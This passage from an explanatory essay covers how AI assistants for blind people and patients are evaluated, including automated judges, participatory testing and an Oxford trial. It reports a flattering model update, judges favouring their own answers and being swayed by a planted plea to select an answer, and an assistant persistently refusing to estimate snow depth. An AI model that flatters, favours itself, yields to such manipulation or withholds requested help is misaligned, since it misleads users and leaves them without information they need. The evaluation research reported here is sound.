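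Fourteen of the 15 participants preferred seeing the variations to a single description, and all of them wanted to use the tool in future. They may well be right that it is useful, but people who judge reliability by whether the models disagree can't tell from using the tool how many errors the models agreed on.

### When every model makes the same mistake

If models disagree, at least one of them is wrong or incomplete. They can also agree on an error, so agreement is much weaker evidence of a correct answer than it seems.

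Suppose three models each misread 100 of 1,000 medicine labels. If their errors are independent, all three will be right on about 729 labels and wrong on only about one, so a user who trusts unanimous answers will almost never be misled.

Now suppose that half of each model's errors are on the same 50 labels, where glare hides the first digit and all three models fill in the most common strength. The other errors are still independent. The three models now agree on about 858 labels and are wrong on 50 of those, or 6%. A single model is wrong 10% of the time, so adding two more removes less than half of the risk, though the user probably thinks it removes nearly all of it.

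Different models can easily make the same errors, because developers train them on overlapping material and they all receive the same blurred photograph or ambiguous English sentence. The blind spreadsheet users described earlier sometimes gained false confidence when a second model repeated the first one's error. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, one participant felt "pretty secure" about whatever appeared in the list of agreements. The experiment didn't measure how often that list was wrong, which is what a user of such a tool most needs to know.

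Anyaegbuna and colleagues also treat agreement between models as evidence. The four models' translations were very similar to one another (0.946 on average), and the researchers argue that if any single model were making systematic errors, its translations would differ from the rest. That is true of errors only one model makes, but agreement doesn't rule out errors that all four make, which can happen even when the models come from different developers.

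Evaluators should test the models on questions with known answers and report how often the models are unanimous and how often the unanimous answer is wrong. They can also look for a second source that fails for different reasons. For example, glare over the printed strength on a medicine box doesn't affect the barcode, and a pharmacist doesn't guess the most common dose because a photograph is blurred.

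### The American rule on human review

US rules under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act require a qualified human translator to review machine translations of critical medical documents. Guidance from October 2024 allows health-care organisations to use an unreviewed machine translation in "exigent circumstances", as long as a qualified translator checks it as soon as practicable.

Anyaegbuna and colleagues described the requirement as current in March 2026, but federal rules can change at short notice, so hospitals should check the latest text. Demand for machine translation is growing. In a survey the researchers cite, 57% of American physicians said they already used AI translation or planned to within a year.

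The researchers worry that the rule could limit access for speakers of languages with few qualified translators. A family that reads only Haitian Creole may wait for a leaflet that a machine could have produced in seconds, or never get one. This is a serious drawback, and the researchers ask whether performance standards might work better, but they say their data can't justify relaxing human review. A performance standard would have to count dangerous errors, because a document can score 0.95 for similarity and still contain the wrong dose.

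The rule applies to health-care organisations, so it doesn't help a patient at home who photographs a discharge letter and asks an assistant to translate it. Back-translation can't help that patient either.

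## Evaluation designed with the people affected

In participatory evaluation, the people affected help choose the tasks, define the errors or judge the results. The best-tested ways of checking a translation help the people who send it but not the patients who receive it, and patients might well have pointed this out if they had helped plan the research.

The people affected can't do all of the evaluation themselves. A blind cook can tell an evaluator that a wrong oven setting matters more than a wrong shirt colour, but can't confirm by sight that the assistant read the dial correctly. Checking the reading takes an oven thermometer or someone who can see the dial. The work is divided in a similar way at each stage of an evaluation.

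| Stage | What affected people add | What they can't supply |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing tasks | what they use an assistant for, or would like to | how common each task is among people who didn't take part |
| Supplying inputs | their own photographs and wording | the right answers |
| Naming error types | failures that outsiders wouldn't count as failures | errors they have never noticed |
| Setting severity | what an error would cost them in daily life | medical or technical consequences they don't know about |
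| Judging answers | whether they can understand and use the answer | whether it is true |
| Deciding on release | which risks they would accept for which benefits | reliable error rates |

Many developers don't involve affected people at any stage. *From White Canes to Edge AI* (2026) compares 22 navigation aids for blind people, and developers reported tests with participants confirmed to be blind or have low vision for only five of them. One of the five tests had four participants, one of them visually impaired. In another, half of the ten participants were sighted people in blindfolds. Even so, that test showed that a belt meant to guide people by vibration confused them in crowds because several motors went off at once, and no accuracy score would have shown this problem.

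### From a survey to test tasks

Before building the benchmark with the unanswerable questions about home videos, Karamolegkou and colleagues surveyed visually impaired people about what they wanted from AI. Blind people helped refine the survey in two rounds of feedback. The team recruited respondents through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and kept 106 after removing some who turned out to have no visual impairment.

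Of these, 87% used AI as a visual assistant or said they would. The problem they raised most was inaccurate answers, which they often said they struggled to check. They also mentioned problems with Braille, handwriting, languages other than English and pictures that make sense only within a particular culture. Few considered bias a serious problem, but this is weak evidence that the assistants are fair, because someone who can't see the pictures is unlikely to notice that an assistant describes some people less accurately than others.

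The researchers used the responses to define five task areas: captions, questions about photographs, Braille, objects in videos, and questions about videos. In several areas, they compared an ordinary test with one based on the respondents' concerns. They tested 12 open models, mostly from 2024. The table gives five of these models' scores out of 100 on three tests, which use different measures.

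| Model | Captions: ordinary → cultural | Questions: English → 34 other languages | Objects: everyday → assistive |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma | 81.0 → 55.0 | 75.6 → 16.9 | not tested |
| MiniCPM-V 2.6 | 78.0 → 74.8 | 72.2 → 30.7 | 65.1 → 44.2 |
| Qwen2-VL | 75.9 → 76.9 | 61.9 → 44.9 | 69.8 → 39.7 |
| InternVL2.5 | 74.3 → 74.8 | 65.1 → 39.1 | 59.1 → 36.5 |
| Phi-3.5 Vision | 71.9 → 62.6 | 59.0 → 36.5 | 52.2 → 25.3 |

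PaliGemma was the best model at answering questions in English and the worst in other languages. All the models tested on video were much worse at recognising things that blind people in particular own, such as a liquid level indicator, which one model called a measuring cup.

For the Braille test, the researchers converted English text into pictures of Braille and asked eight models to transcribe it. Seven scored below 10 out of 100, and Qwen2-VL scored 74. Training on Braille examples then raised Llama 3.2 from 8.5 to 86. So the gap was fairly easy to close, and it had probably stayed open because few developers had thought to test for it. (The pictures were computer-generated, with artificial flaws such as blur. Photographs of raised dots on paper may be harder.)

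The multilingual results are less reliable than they look. Respondents chose the topic but didn't write the questions. The team machine-translated 500 existing English questions and used back-translation to choose among the candidate translations. Reviewers checked samples in seven languages and found that about one in six translations was wrong, often because a brand name had been translated as an ordinary word. Some models also answered in English whatever the language of the question. The drop in scores therefore reflects faulty questions and ignored instructions as well as failures to understand the photograph. Blind speakers of Greek or Swahili could have supplied better questions.

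The researchers also decided which concerns to leave out. The survey included questions about navigation, on which respondents were divided, but the benchmark doesn't test it. The researchers acknowledge this limitation. Respondents also complained about slow answers and privacy, which the benchmark doesn't measure either.

### Blind people's own questions

In *Say It My Way*, Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues (2026) collected the questions from blind people. Their 11 participants, four totally blind and seven legally blind, used Be My AI (versions 6.0 to 6.3). In a lab session, each participant tried five tasks, such as finding the exit door, and learned to steer the app by calling a reply helpful or unhelpful, asking for less detail, stating their goal, giving their reasons, or describing what an object looks like. They then used the app at home for ten days and discussed the results in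 an interview.

The 363 interactions from daily life look quite different from the older VizWiz collection. Only 9% of questions here ask what something is, compared with 44% in VizWiz, probably because Be My AI describes every photograph before the user can ask anything. Almost 10% of interactions included a question about where something was, although the app isn't designed as a mobility aid, according to its terms. A typical conversation had three turns and the longest had 21, so a benchmark with one photograph and one question covers little of this use.

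Participants also showed which controls they would use in practice. In the lab, 10 of the 11 liked the idea of finding an object by describing its appearance. At home, they did this in fewer than 7% of interactions. Describing an object requires knowing what it looks like, and one participant wasn't sure what her own keychain looked like. An evaluation based only on the lab interviews would have given this feature far too much weight.

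Participants' judgements of whether the app had worked are harder to use. They reported success in at least 286 of the 363 interactions. When the app told one participant that her bag of salad had expired in February 2024, she knew that couldn't be right. But a few participants accepted wrong readings of microwave panels and washing machine knobs because they had no easy way to check. In the lab, one participant called the app's reply helpful even though she hadn't found the door with it. The researchers suggest participants may have wanted to be positive about the technology they were testing.

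The team published 408 of the 418 interactions from the lab and the diaries. Participants reviewed each of their own interactions and withheld ten, and the researchers redacted personal details from some of the rest. The published notes include each person's goal, the setting and whether they reported success. A reported success can include an undetected error, so anyone using the collection to measure accuracy needs sighted people to compare the replies with the photographs.

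### Errors in accurate descriptions

Sighted checkers can miss failures unrelated to accuracy. Kim and colleagues asked blind and low-vision people to rebuild 3D models in clay from spoken descriptions, and identified four ways a description can fail. The first author is blind and has used spoken descriptions to design 3D models. Before the main study, he had 12 sighted people describe models to him, and he later helped analyse the sessions.

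Here are the four failures in an invented example, with a blind person asking an assistant about a washing machine.

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The assistant says the dial is at 60 degrees, but it is at 40. |
| Completeness | It can't tell that the child lock is on, so it doesn't mention it. |
| Expression | It says the start button is at the top left of the image. |
| Navigation | It knows about the child lock but will mention it only if asked. |

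A sighted checker would catch the wrong temperature, and probably the missing child lock. The checker would mark the start button's location correct because it is at the top left of the image, but the user doesn't know where the edges of the image are. Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues' participants made this complaint, and some wanted directions such as "to the left of your hand". The last failure is the hardest to find by reading the answers because the assistant has the information, so the evaluator has to watch someone try to wash their clothes.

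Kim and colleagues recommend testing in two phases. Participants first show what they have understood, for instance by building the model in clay, and then use that understanding to specify a change. Gaps in understanding often appeared only in the second phase. One participant built a dragon without claws and wondered about claws only when choosing a change. The study is good evidence that such gaps exist, but not of how common they are with a real assistant. The sighted researchers read from prepared scripts and declined any question the scripts didn't cover, whereas an AI might have made up an answer. One sighted researcher scored all the clay models, and a poor model may just mean that the participant is bad at working with clay.

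For harmful content, *DisaBench* (2026) combines two kinds of knowledge at this stage. Red-teamers, who deliberately provoke a model into misbehaving, contributed patterns they had seen in their work. People with disabilities recognised the same patterns from their own use of AI, added others and helped to decide what counts as harm. (*VIABLE* (2026), a benchmark for AI graders, has its own list of 12 failure types.)

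### What an error costs the user

In rheumatology, patients have changed what researchers measure. OMERACT, an international group that recommends outcomes for trials of arthritis treatments, invited patients to its 2002 meeting. They said that fatigue, which trials rarely measured, was among the worst parts of the disease. The group later recommended measuring it in trials of rheumatoid arthritis. After patients had identified fatigue as important, researchers still had to develop and test questionnaires before they could tell whether a drug reduced it.

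Patients could do something similar for health assistants, such as rating the financial harm that NOHARM's physicians left out. But a patient may not know that a missed blood test could lead to kidney failure, so it makes sense for a doctor to first explain what an error could lead to and for patients to then say how bad that would be. Similarly, someone who knows about ovens could explain what happens when a chicken is cooked at the wrong temperature, and the blind cook could then say how many wrong answers about shirt colour they would accept to avoid one wrong oven temperature.

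### Blind and sighted raters

Sighted people are much easier to recruit than blind people. *Context Matters for Image Descriptions for Accessibility* (Kreiss, Bennett and colleagues, 2022) reports that their ratings can largely replace those of blind people. In the study, 16 blind and low-vision people and 59 sighted people rated descriptions of pictures in Wikipedia articles. The two groups' ratings correlated on every question, and both groups cared about how relevant a description was to the article.

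Blind participants tended to rate longer descriptions higher, while sighted participants' ratings were unrelated to length. Many guidelines recommend short descriptions, possibly because sighted people write the guidelines. The blind participants' preference is compatible with Be My AI users' complaints of too much detail, because the Wikipedia descriptions averaged about 25 words, while the app produced a median of 160 words per interaction in the diaries. People are also usually in less of a hurry when reading an encyclopedia than when looking for their keys.

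*Long-Form Answers to Visual Questions from Blind and Low Vision People* (Huh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports a more worrying difference. Blind and sighted people rated answers by human experts and by models such as GPT-4V. Blind evaluators tended to find wrong answers more plausible than sighted evaluators did, and extra details less relevant. Huh and colleagues conclude that sighted people who can't see the picture are a poor substitute for blind users. Kreiss and colleagues had found that hiding the picture from sighted raters made little difference, but people wrote all the descriptions in that study. Models invent details more often, which may be why blind and sighted raters differed more in the later study.

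Some researchers nevertheless ask blind people to rate accuracy. In *VideoA11y* (2025), 40 blind and low-vision people listened to video descriptions written by an AI system and by inexperienced human describers. They preferred the AI's descriptions in 180 of 200 comparisons and rated them more accurate. The preferences are good evidence of which descriptions people enjoy and can follow, but the accuracy ratings mostly reflect how believable the descriptions sounded.

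Venugopalan, Tan and colleagues (2026) divide the work more sensibly in *Mind The Gap (MTG-AD)*. Eight sighted raters compared descriptions with the video, while seven blind and low-vision people judged whether the soundtrack made sense without the picture. The blind and low-vision listeners chose the professional description over Gemini 2.5 Flash's in 15 of 28 comparisons, which is practically a tie. Their accuracy ratings correlated slightly negatively (−0.26) with an automatic accuracy score based on the professional descriptions, and slightly positively (0.24) with one based on the video itself. With 28 ratings from seven people, both correlations could easily be due to chance, though the researchers present the difference as an improvement.

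The setup also hid a problem from the listeners. In an earlier pilot, blind people had said that descriptions talking over speech were among the things that most spoiled a video. The player in the main study cut off each description when someone started speaking, so the listeners never heard an overlap and only the sighted raters could judge it.

Kim, An and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?*, asked six blind and low-vision people to rate directions for walking through street scenes, then used their responses to set criteria for sighted raters. The six wanted a short overview followed by details, with distances in metres or steps. They also said whether a description made them afraid and whether they could act on it.

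Sighted people can't answer those last two questions for someone else, so the researchers replaced them with checks that 25 sighted annotators could make against the photograph: whether directions and distances were right, whether the description mentioned hazards, and whether it made anything up. This is a practical way to get thousands of ratings when the panel has only six people, but it changes some of what is measured. The panel had said that the descriptions reduced their fear, which a wrong description can also do. Checking for hazards avoids this problem but doesn't measure fear. GPT-4o mini also wrote the requests that the descriptions answered, and the blind panel only confirmed that the requests were realistic, so nobody knows what the panel would have asked.

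In an earlier study, *How Blind and Low-Vision Individuals Prefer Large Vision-Language Model-Generated Scene Descriptions* (2025), participants did not consistently prefer descriptions that GPT-4o had refined, which is a reason not to guess what users want.

Children's ratings can also mean something different from what an adult expects. Some of the pupils who built their own chatbots used "trustworthy" to mean that the chatbot was reliably wrong. An evaluator who collected only trust scores would have taken this as praise for accuracy. The pupils were designing chatbots, not an evaluation, but an evaluation could also start by asking children what they mean by a trustworthy answer. Adults who know the facts could then check whether the answers were right.

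### A say in the release

People affected by a product rarely get to decide whether it is ready. OpenAI counted users' approval in favour of launching its flattering GPT-4o update, but those users had only said which answers they liked and had not been asked what risk they would accept.

A user panel could set conditions before testing starts. Blind panel members might accept an assistant's current error rate for choosing clothes but want it to stop reading appliance dials until it gets fewer than one in 200 wrong. Someone else would have to measure the error rates for them. They could accept risks only for people in a similar position, so a panel of confident users who live with sighted partners shouldn't decide for someone who lives alone.

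Two projects gave disabled people real authority on a smaller scale. A sighted and a blind professional produced each description in the collection by Venugopalan and colleagues, and the blind partner reviewed the finished soundtrack before the pair approved it. The developers of one of the navigation aids recruited participants under a protocol that a disabled people's federation had approved.

### Small samples and experienced volunteers

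Most of these studies have between six and 20 blind participants. Whether that is enough depends on what the evaluator wants to know. If a problem affects a share *p* of users, the chance that at least one of *n* randomly chosen participants has it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Share of users with the problem | 11 participants | 106 participants |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 91% | almost 100% |
| 5% | 43% | over 99% |
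| 1% | 10% | 66% |

Eleven people will probably reveal a common problem and miss a rare one, but they are too few to give a good estimate of how common a problem is. If about half of them report it, the margin of error is roughly 30 percentage points either way, compared with 10 for a survey of 106. The table also assumes that everyone who has the problem notices it. If only half do, the chance that at least one of 11 people reports a problem affecting 20% of people falls from 91% to 69%, and if nobody can notice it, a larger panel won't help.

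Samples are small partly because recruitment is hard. Kreiss and colleagues point out that blind people are a small population and that many crowd-work websites are inaccessible to them. Researchers therefore often use mailing lists, organisations of blind people and personal contacts, which tend to reach people who are already interested in technology. All but one of the participants in *Say It My Way* had used Be My Eyes, Seeing AI or a similar service.

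Experienced users know more about what can go wrong, but beginners make different mistakes. In the clay study, two participants without technical experience rated their confidence in their understanding of both models at 7, the highest rating, but the researcher gave all their clay models the lowest score, 1, for both the parts and how they fitted together. Another beginner was much less confident and did better, so inexperience doesn't always lead to overconfidence. Kim and colleagues found only two experienced 3D modellers when recruiting, but they argue for studying both groups because both would use the finished product. Reporting the groups separately would also keep experienced users' skill from hiding the errors that beginners miss.

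### Payment and power

Helping to improve a commercial product is work, and companies often get it free through thumbs-up buttons and volunteer testing. Participants in the studies here were paid. Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues gave participants $300 for an estimated 15 hours, or $20 an hour, and chose a fixed sum so that nobody had a financial reason to use the app more than they wanted. Kim and colleagues gave $50 for a session of up to an hour. Respondents to the survey of 106 people received an average of £9 an hour, which was below the British minimum wage for adults, though they could live in any country.

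Paying participants doesn't give them a say in the result. Researchers can pay people well, ask about navigation and then leave it out. They may have good reasons, since testing navigation is dangerous and expensive, but respondents who never hear those reasons can't challenge them. Evaluators could publish what participants asked for alongside what the evaluation tested, and explain the differences. They could also hire affected people as researchers. The clay study's first author, who is blind, helped choose the question and interpret the results, which survey respondents can't do.

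Giving users more power could also make an assistant less safe, because when people say what they prefer, they can't take account of errors they have never noticed. The six panel members who rated walking directions preferred exact distances to general warnings about cars. One participant in *Say It My Way* wanted a "hurry button" that would reduce the answer to whether his clothes had a stain. Short answers are easier to use, but they leave less room for the assistant to say that the photograph was blurred.

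That is a reason to test what users ask for rather than ignore it. An evaluator can run the same photographs through the short and long versions, then count the errors each makes and how many of them users miss. If the short version is just as safe for checking clothes but not for reading oven dials, the assistant can offer the button only for clothes. Caution can also leave users without information they need. Be My AI persistently avoided estimating distances, even when one participant asked it to guess how deep the snow was, so he had to decide without an estimate whether to walk through it.

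## Automated judges in place of users and experts

Testing a short and a long version of every answer, as with the "hurry button", doubles the number of answers to grade. Experts' time is expensive and blind participants are hard to recruit, so evaluators often use an automated judge, an AI model that grades another model's answers. HealthBench, NOHARM and VisAssist each depend on one. *Artificial Authority*, a 2026 review of automated judges in medicine, describes an experiment in which a judge took 22 seconds to grade a summary of a patient's records, while physicians took about ten minutes. The judge's scores were close to the physicians'.

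A judge's mistakes do more harm when users can't check the answers. Suppose a judge misses ten of an assistant's errors, so nobody fixes them. Users who catch 90% of errors would miss one of the ten, while users who catch none would miss them all. Training assistants on a judge's grades also rewards errors the judge misses, just as training on people's ratings rewards errors those people miss.

### Judging answers for blind users

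*VIABLE* (May 2026) tests whether judges can find errors in answers meant for blind people. It starts from 10,595 questions about video clips, each with a reference answer. The clips come from three collections: 2,014 show outdoor walks, 5,376 show indoor scenes from VisAssist, and 3,205 show close-ups of hands using objects. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite the reference answers so that each contained one or two failures from a list of 12.

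| Group | Failure | What the answer does |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Wrong object or attribute | gets an object's identity, number or state wrong |
| | Wrong position | confuses left and right, for example |
| | Misread text or detail | misreads a label or misses a small but critical cue |
| | Omitted evidence | leaves out something important that is visible, or doesn't say that the view is unclear |
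| Reasoning | Wrong steps | skips a step or puts steps in the wrong order |
| | Unjustified inference | states a guess as fact |
| | Internal contradiction | makes two statements that can't both be true |
| Action | Safety violation | suggests something risky or leaves out a warning |
| | No usable guidance | is too vague to act on |
| | No request for a clearer image | answers definitely although the picture is ambiguous |
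| Interaction | Redundancy | buries the information in repetition |
| | Truncation | stops before giving the essential information |

In one rewritten answer, Claude left out a seating area and added a false claim that the path was safe. The full benchmark has 312,365 samples. Of these, 222,073 test whether judges can name the failures, 73,792 test for biases, and 16,500 test consistency and resistance to manipulation. Each question has about 29 samples, which overlap heavily, like the variants in NOHARM.

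The table shows three of the seven judges tested: the two commercial ones and Qwen3-VL-8B, the open model that was best at naming failures. Judges could name up to two failures per answer. They compared each pair of answers in both orders, and the table counts a preference only if it was the same in both.

| Result | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named the single failure | 52.6% | 45.9% | 24.6% |
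| Named both of two failures | 20.6% | 15.0% | 3.7% |
| Preferred the reference answer to a flawed version | 65.4% | 50.2% | 27.5% |
| Preferred its own answer to the reference answer | 94.2% | 73.3% | 87.8% |
| Preferred a padded version of the reference answer | 2.9% | 4.1% | 30.2% |
| Chose a flawed answer with an added plea to select it | 9.4% | 8.1% | 47.2% |
| Gave the same verdict three times | 65.9% | 90.3% | 87.6% |

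Picking two failures at random would include the right one 17% of the time, so Qwen was only somewhat better than guessing. GPT-5.4's score of 52.6% isn't its detection rate, because a judge that notices a missing warning about a step can still lose the point by calling it omitted evidence instead of a safety violation. This part of the benchmark also contains no unaltered answers, so it can't show how often judges find fault with good ones. The third row is closer to what an evaluator needs to know. Even with the correct answer next to the flawed one, GPT-5.4 reliably preferred the correct one only about two-thirds of the time.

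The commercial judges had the most trouble with omitted evidence, internal contradictions and failures to ask for a clearer image. Blind users are also unlikely to notice omissions or blurred images.

Self-preference may not fully explain the 94.2% figure, because GPT-5.4's answers may sometimes have been better than the reference answers. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) gives clearer evidence of bias because experts had judged the same texts. The audit, at a German university hospital, had six open models compare discharge summaries written by people and by an AI model. Experts preferred the human-written summary in 84.6% of comparisons, while one of the best-aligned judges did so in 66.3%. Reversing the order of a pair sometimes changed a judge's choice, and all six judges switched to the AI-written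 text more often than away from it. The model that wrote the AI summaries wasn't the most biased judge, so the judges seem to favour AI-written text in general, not just their own.

Another limit of *VIABLE* is that Claude wrote the failures that it and the other judges had to find, and real failures may be subtler. Two members of the research team checked 200 of the altered answers and found the intended failure in 94.8% of them and an unintended one in 6.8%. Newer models are available and probably make better judges, so the kinds of failure the tested judges struggled with are more useful to know than their scores.

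### Extracting the evidence first

The researchers also tried to improve the judges. Training Qwen on 10,000 of their examples hardly helped. A four-stage procedure worked better:

1. The judge reads the answer without the video and looks for redundancy and truncation.
2. Other software detects the objects in the video, estimates their distances and tracks them.
3. The judge uses this evidence to look for failures of perception, reasoning and action, one group at a time.
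4. It reports the two failures it is most confident about.

With this procedure, the share of single failures that the judges GPT-5.4 and Qwen named rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points. GPT-5.4 still named only 53% to 59% of them, depending on the video collection. The procedure took 64 to 124 seconds per answer, up from about 13.5.

The researchers tested whether better judging leads to better answers by having a model revise its answers using the judges' feedback. Two of them compared the results and found that, with the procedure, the share of revisions that beat the original was 27 percentage points higher for indoor scenes but only 3 points higher for outdoor walks, where mistakes are most likely to injure someone.

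Two blind or low-vision people then each compared 20 pairs of revised answers. They preferred the answer based on the new procedure in 67.5% of comparisons and the one based on ordinary judging in 17.5%, with the rest tied. They judged how clear, helpful and safe the answers seemed, not whether they matched the video, so the pilot provides little evidence about accuracy.

### Agreement with clinicians

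Most research on automated judges in high-stakes settings comes from health care. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies published up to February 2026. In 54 of them, judges graded support for clinical decisions, such as diagnoses. Another 28 studies covered clinical documents, 24 covered medical questions and answers, and 22 covered communication, mostly with patients. OpenAI's models served as judges in 90 of the studies.

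Researchers usually validate a judge by comparing its grades with those of clinicians. The simplest measure is the share of grades that match, which ranged from 66% to 96% in the 13 studies the review compares, with a median of 83%. Some matches happen by chance, especially if most answers are good, so other studies report Cohen's kappa:

**kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)**

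Kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, ranged from 0.59 to 0.88 in ten studies. A third measure, correlation, ranged from 0.40 to 0.94. It shows whether the judge and clinicians rank answers similarly, so a judge that scores every answer two points too high can still have a perfect correlation.

Agreement tends to be high when automated judges check specific facts and lower when they rate subjective qualities, such as those of counselling replies. Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 when it checked medical concepts, but 0.24 when the concepts had been altered. Agreement also depends on which experts the judge is compared with. One judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority 51%. Li and colleagues cite a study in which a judge did worse in Kinyarwanda than in English, and that gap matters for people who depend on translation.

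### High agreement and missed critical errors

Suppose doctors find critical errors in 20 of 1,000 answers, and evaluators compare three judges with them.

| | Judge A | Judge B | Approves everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical errors caught (of 20) | 5 | 19 | 0 |
| Sound answers wrongly flagged (of 980) | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| Agreement with doctors | 98.5% | 91.9% | 98.0% |
| Kappa | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0 |

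Judge A has the highest agreement but misses three-quarters of the critical errors. The judge that approves everything scores poorly on kappa, but A still ranks above B. B is far better for patients who can't check the answers, and a doctor would have to read only the 99 answers B flagged to find 19 of the 20 errors.

Pakull and colleagues found this pattern when judges looked for errors in letters to cancer patients. The judge that caught the most errors, 90%, had the lowest chance-corrected agreement with experts (0.52) because it raised many false alarms. Another judge caught only 13% of the errors but had higher agreement. Even the best judge missed about 10% of the errors that experts considered major or critical, and with so few letters the true figure could be from 5% to 18%.

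*Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (Collaco, Wood and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results from the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group. The judge assessed an assistant's answers in 1,285 real exchanges with surgical patients, using approved clinical guidance and a detailed set of rules. Its classifications matched the physicians' in 93.1% of cases. It passed 913 answers as correct, but the physicians considered 35 of them wrong. Physicians who read only the 372 answers it flagged, less than a third of the total, would have found 322 of the 357 wrong ones.

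That is a useful saving, but the judge still passed about one in ten wrong answers. The researchers examined 50 good answers that the judge had rejected, but not the 35 wrong ones it had passed, so readers can't tell whether those 35 included a dangerous dose or just an incomplete explanation. The judge and the assistant also ran on the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they may miss the same errors.

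### Judges and omissions

Omissions made up most of the severe errors in NOHARM, and judges are especially bad at noticing them. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) made 500 pairs of clinical notes that differed by one error. Eight versions of a judge graded the notes against a transcript of the consultation. They gave the flawed note the lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an addition or alteration, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission. Random guessing would achieve 50%.

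As in *VIABLE*, it helped to split up the task. A judge told to list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note caught 36.9% of the notes with omissions, with false alarms on 6.2% of complete notes. The best ordinary version caught 8.3% with a similar false-alarm rate. (The researchers work for a company that sells AI evaluation, but they report that their own product's judge also did badly on omissions.)

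When a patient asks a chatbot a question, there is no transcript from which to list facts. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested three models as judges of whether answers to patients left out important information. Given one complete and one incomplete answer, each chosen at random, the judges would score the complete one higher 49% to 66% of the time. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would have had to review at least 90% of all answers, so screening would have saved them little work.

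Judges that wrote their own checklists of what the answer should contain still performed at chance (50% to 51%). Judges did much better with checklists written by clinicians, but DeLucia and colleagues discount this result because they had used the same checklists to decide which answers were complete. Even when a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, they fully agreed on what was missing only about a quarter of the time.

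### Dividing the work

Judges can still save experts a lot of reading if they get the right evidence and help from simpler software. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) planted 416 errors in the work of AI systems that order drugs and tests in simulated hospital records, and compared each flawed run with a correct version. Judges that saw only the final answer flagged more than half of the correct runs and were no more likely to flag the flawed ones. When they saw the whole record, the false alarm rate fell to about 6%.

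A majority of the six judges caught 87% of the planted errors, and a rule-based program caught 71%. Together they caught 97%, mostly because the program found 70% of the misreported values, such as a laboratory result that contradicts the record, while the judges found only 35%. The 97% somewhat overstates how well the combination works, because Ghafouri had chosen correct runs that the program approved, so the program couldn't raise false alarms. A label-reading assistant could use a similar program to check whether the strength it reads out exists for that medicine, though this wouldn't catch 200 mg in place of 100 mg if the manufacturer sells both.

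Experts should read every answer in the most dangerous categories, regardless of the judge's verdict. Answers can be categorized by the question's topic, so this review doesn't depend on the judge detecting an error. Suppose an assistant gives 10,000 answers, of which 1,000 concern medicines or urgent symptoms. There are 100 critical errors, 90 of them in those 1,000 answers. The judge catches 90% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of sound answers, and experts catch every error they read.

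| | Answers experts read | Critical errors missed |
|---|---|---|
| Judge screens everything | 585 | 10 |
| Experts read the 1,000, judge screens the rest | about 1,459 | 1 |

The second arrangement takes two and a half times as much reading and leaves a tenth of the errors. Experts should also read a random sample of the answers the judge passed, in case a dangerous topic is missing from the list.

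Evaluators can test a judge by planting errors in answers and reporting the results by severity. They can include an unaltered copy of each answer to measure false alarms. In Ghafouri's experiment, MedGemma, a model with medical training, missed four of nine tenfold overdoses, while the other five judges caught all nine. A judge that catches all nine could still be missing 28% of such overdoses in general. Catching 60 out of 60 would lower that figure to about 5%. Evaluators should repeat the test whenever they change the judge or its instructions. When Pakull and colleagues added worked examples to the instructions, one judge's detection rate for errors in patients' letters rose by 17 percentage points, and another's fell by 15.

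## Whether benchmark scores predict harm to users

Even a judge that caught every error would grade only the answers, but the harm comes from what people do after reading them. Predictive validity is how well a test score forecasts the outcome that matters in use. A driving theory test has it if people who score higher later have fewer crashes. To check a benchmark's predictive validity, an evaluator needs scores for many models and outcomes for real users of the same models. If users of the higher-scoring models come to less harm, the benchmark is a sound basis for choosing a model.

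An evaluator can also compare tasks instead of models. If a model scores badly on questions about gallstones, people who ask it about their gallstones should do badly too.

Testing whether benchmark scores predict harm requires both scores and user outcomes, and the outcomes are harder to collect. NOHARM compares its scores with medical exam scores across 31 models, but the comparison involves no users, so it provides no data on outcomes.

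### The Oxford trial

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) collected user outcomes for three models. Between August and October 2024, they recruited 1,298 UK adults in groups that resembled the national population. Each participant got one or two of ten medical scenarios and had to respond as though they were at home with the symptoms. The scenarios included a 20-year-old student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema, a common cold, gallstones and a blood clot in the lung. They also contained irrelevant details, so participants had to work out what mattered.

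Participants chose a level of care from five options (self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, the emergency department or an ambulance) and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario. Four other doctors, who didn't know those answers, had listed the relevant conditions.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (which searches the internet before it answers) or a control group, who could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

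| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| A relevant condition comes up in the user's conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User names a relevant condition | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| User chooses the right care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

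On average, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when they worked alone, but their users did so less than 34.5% of the time. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times the users' odds, which means it named one 48% of the time or less. It was also more likely than the users to name the most serious conditions.

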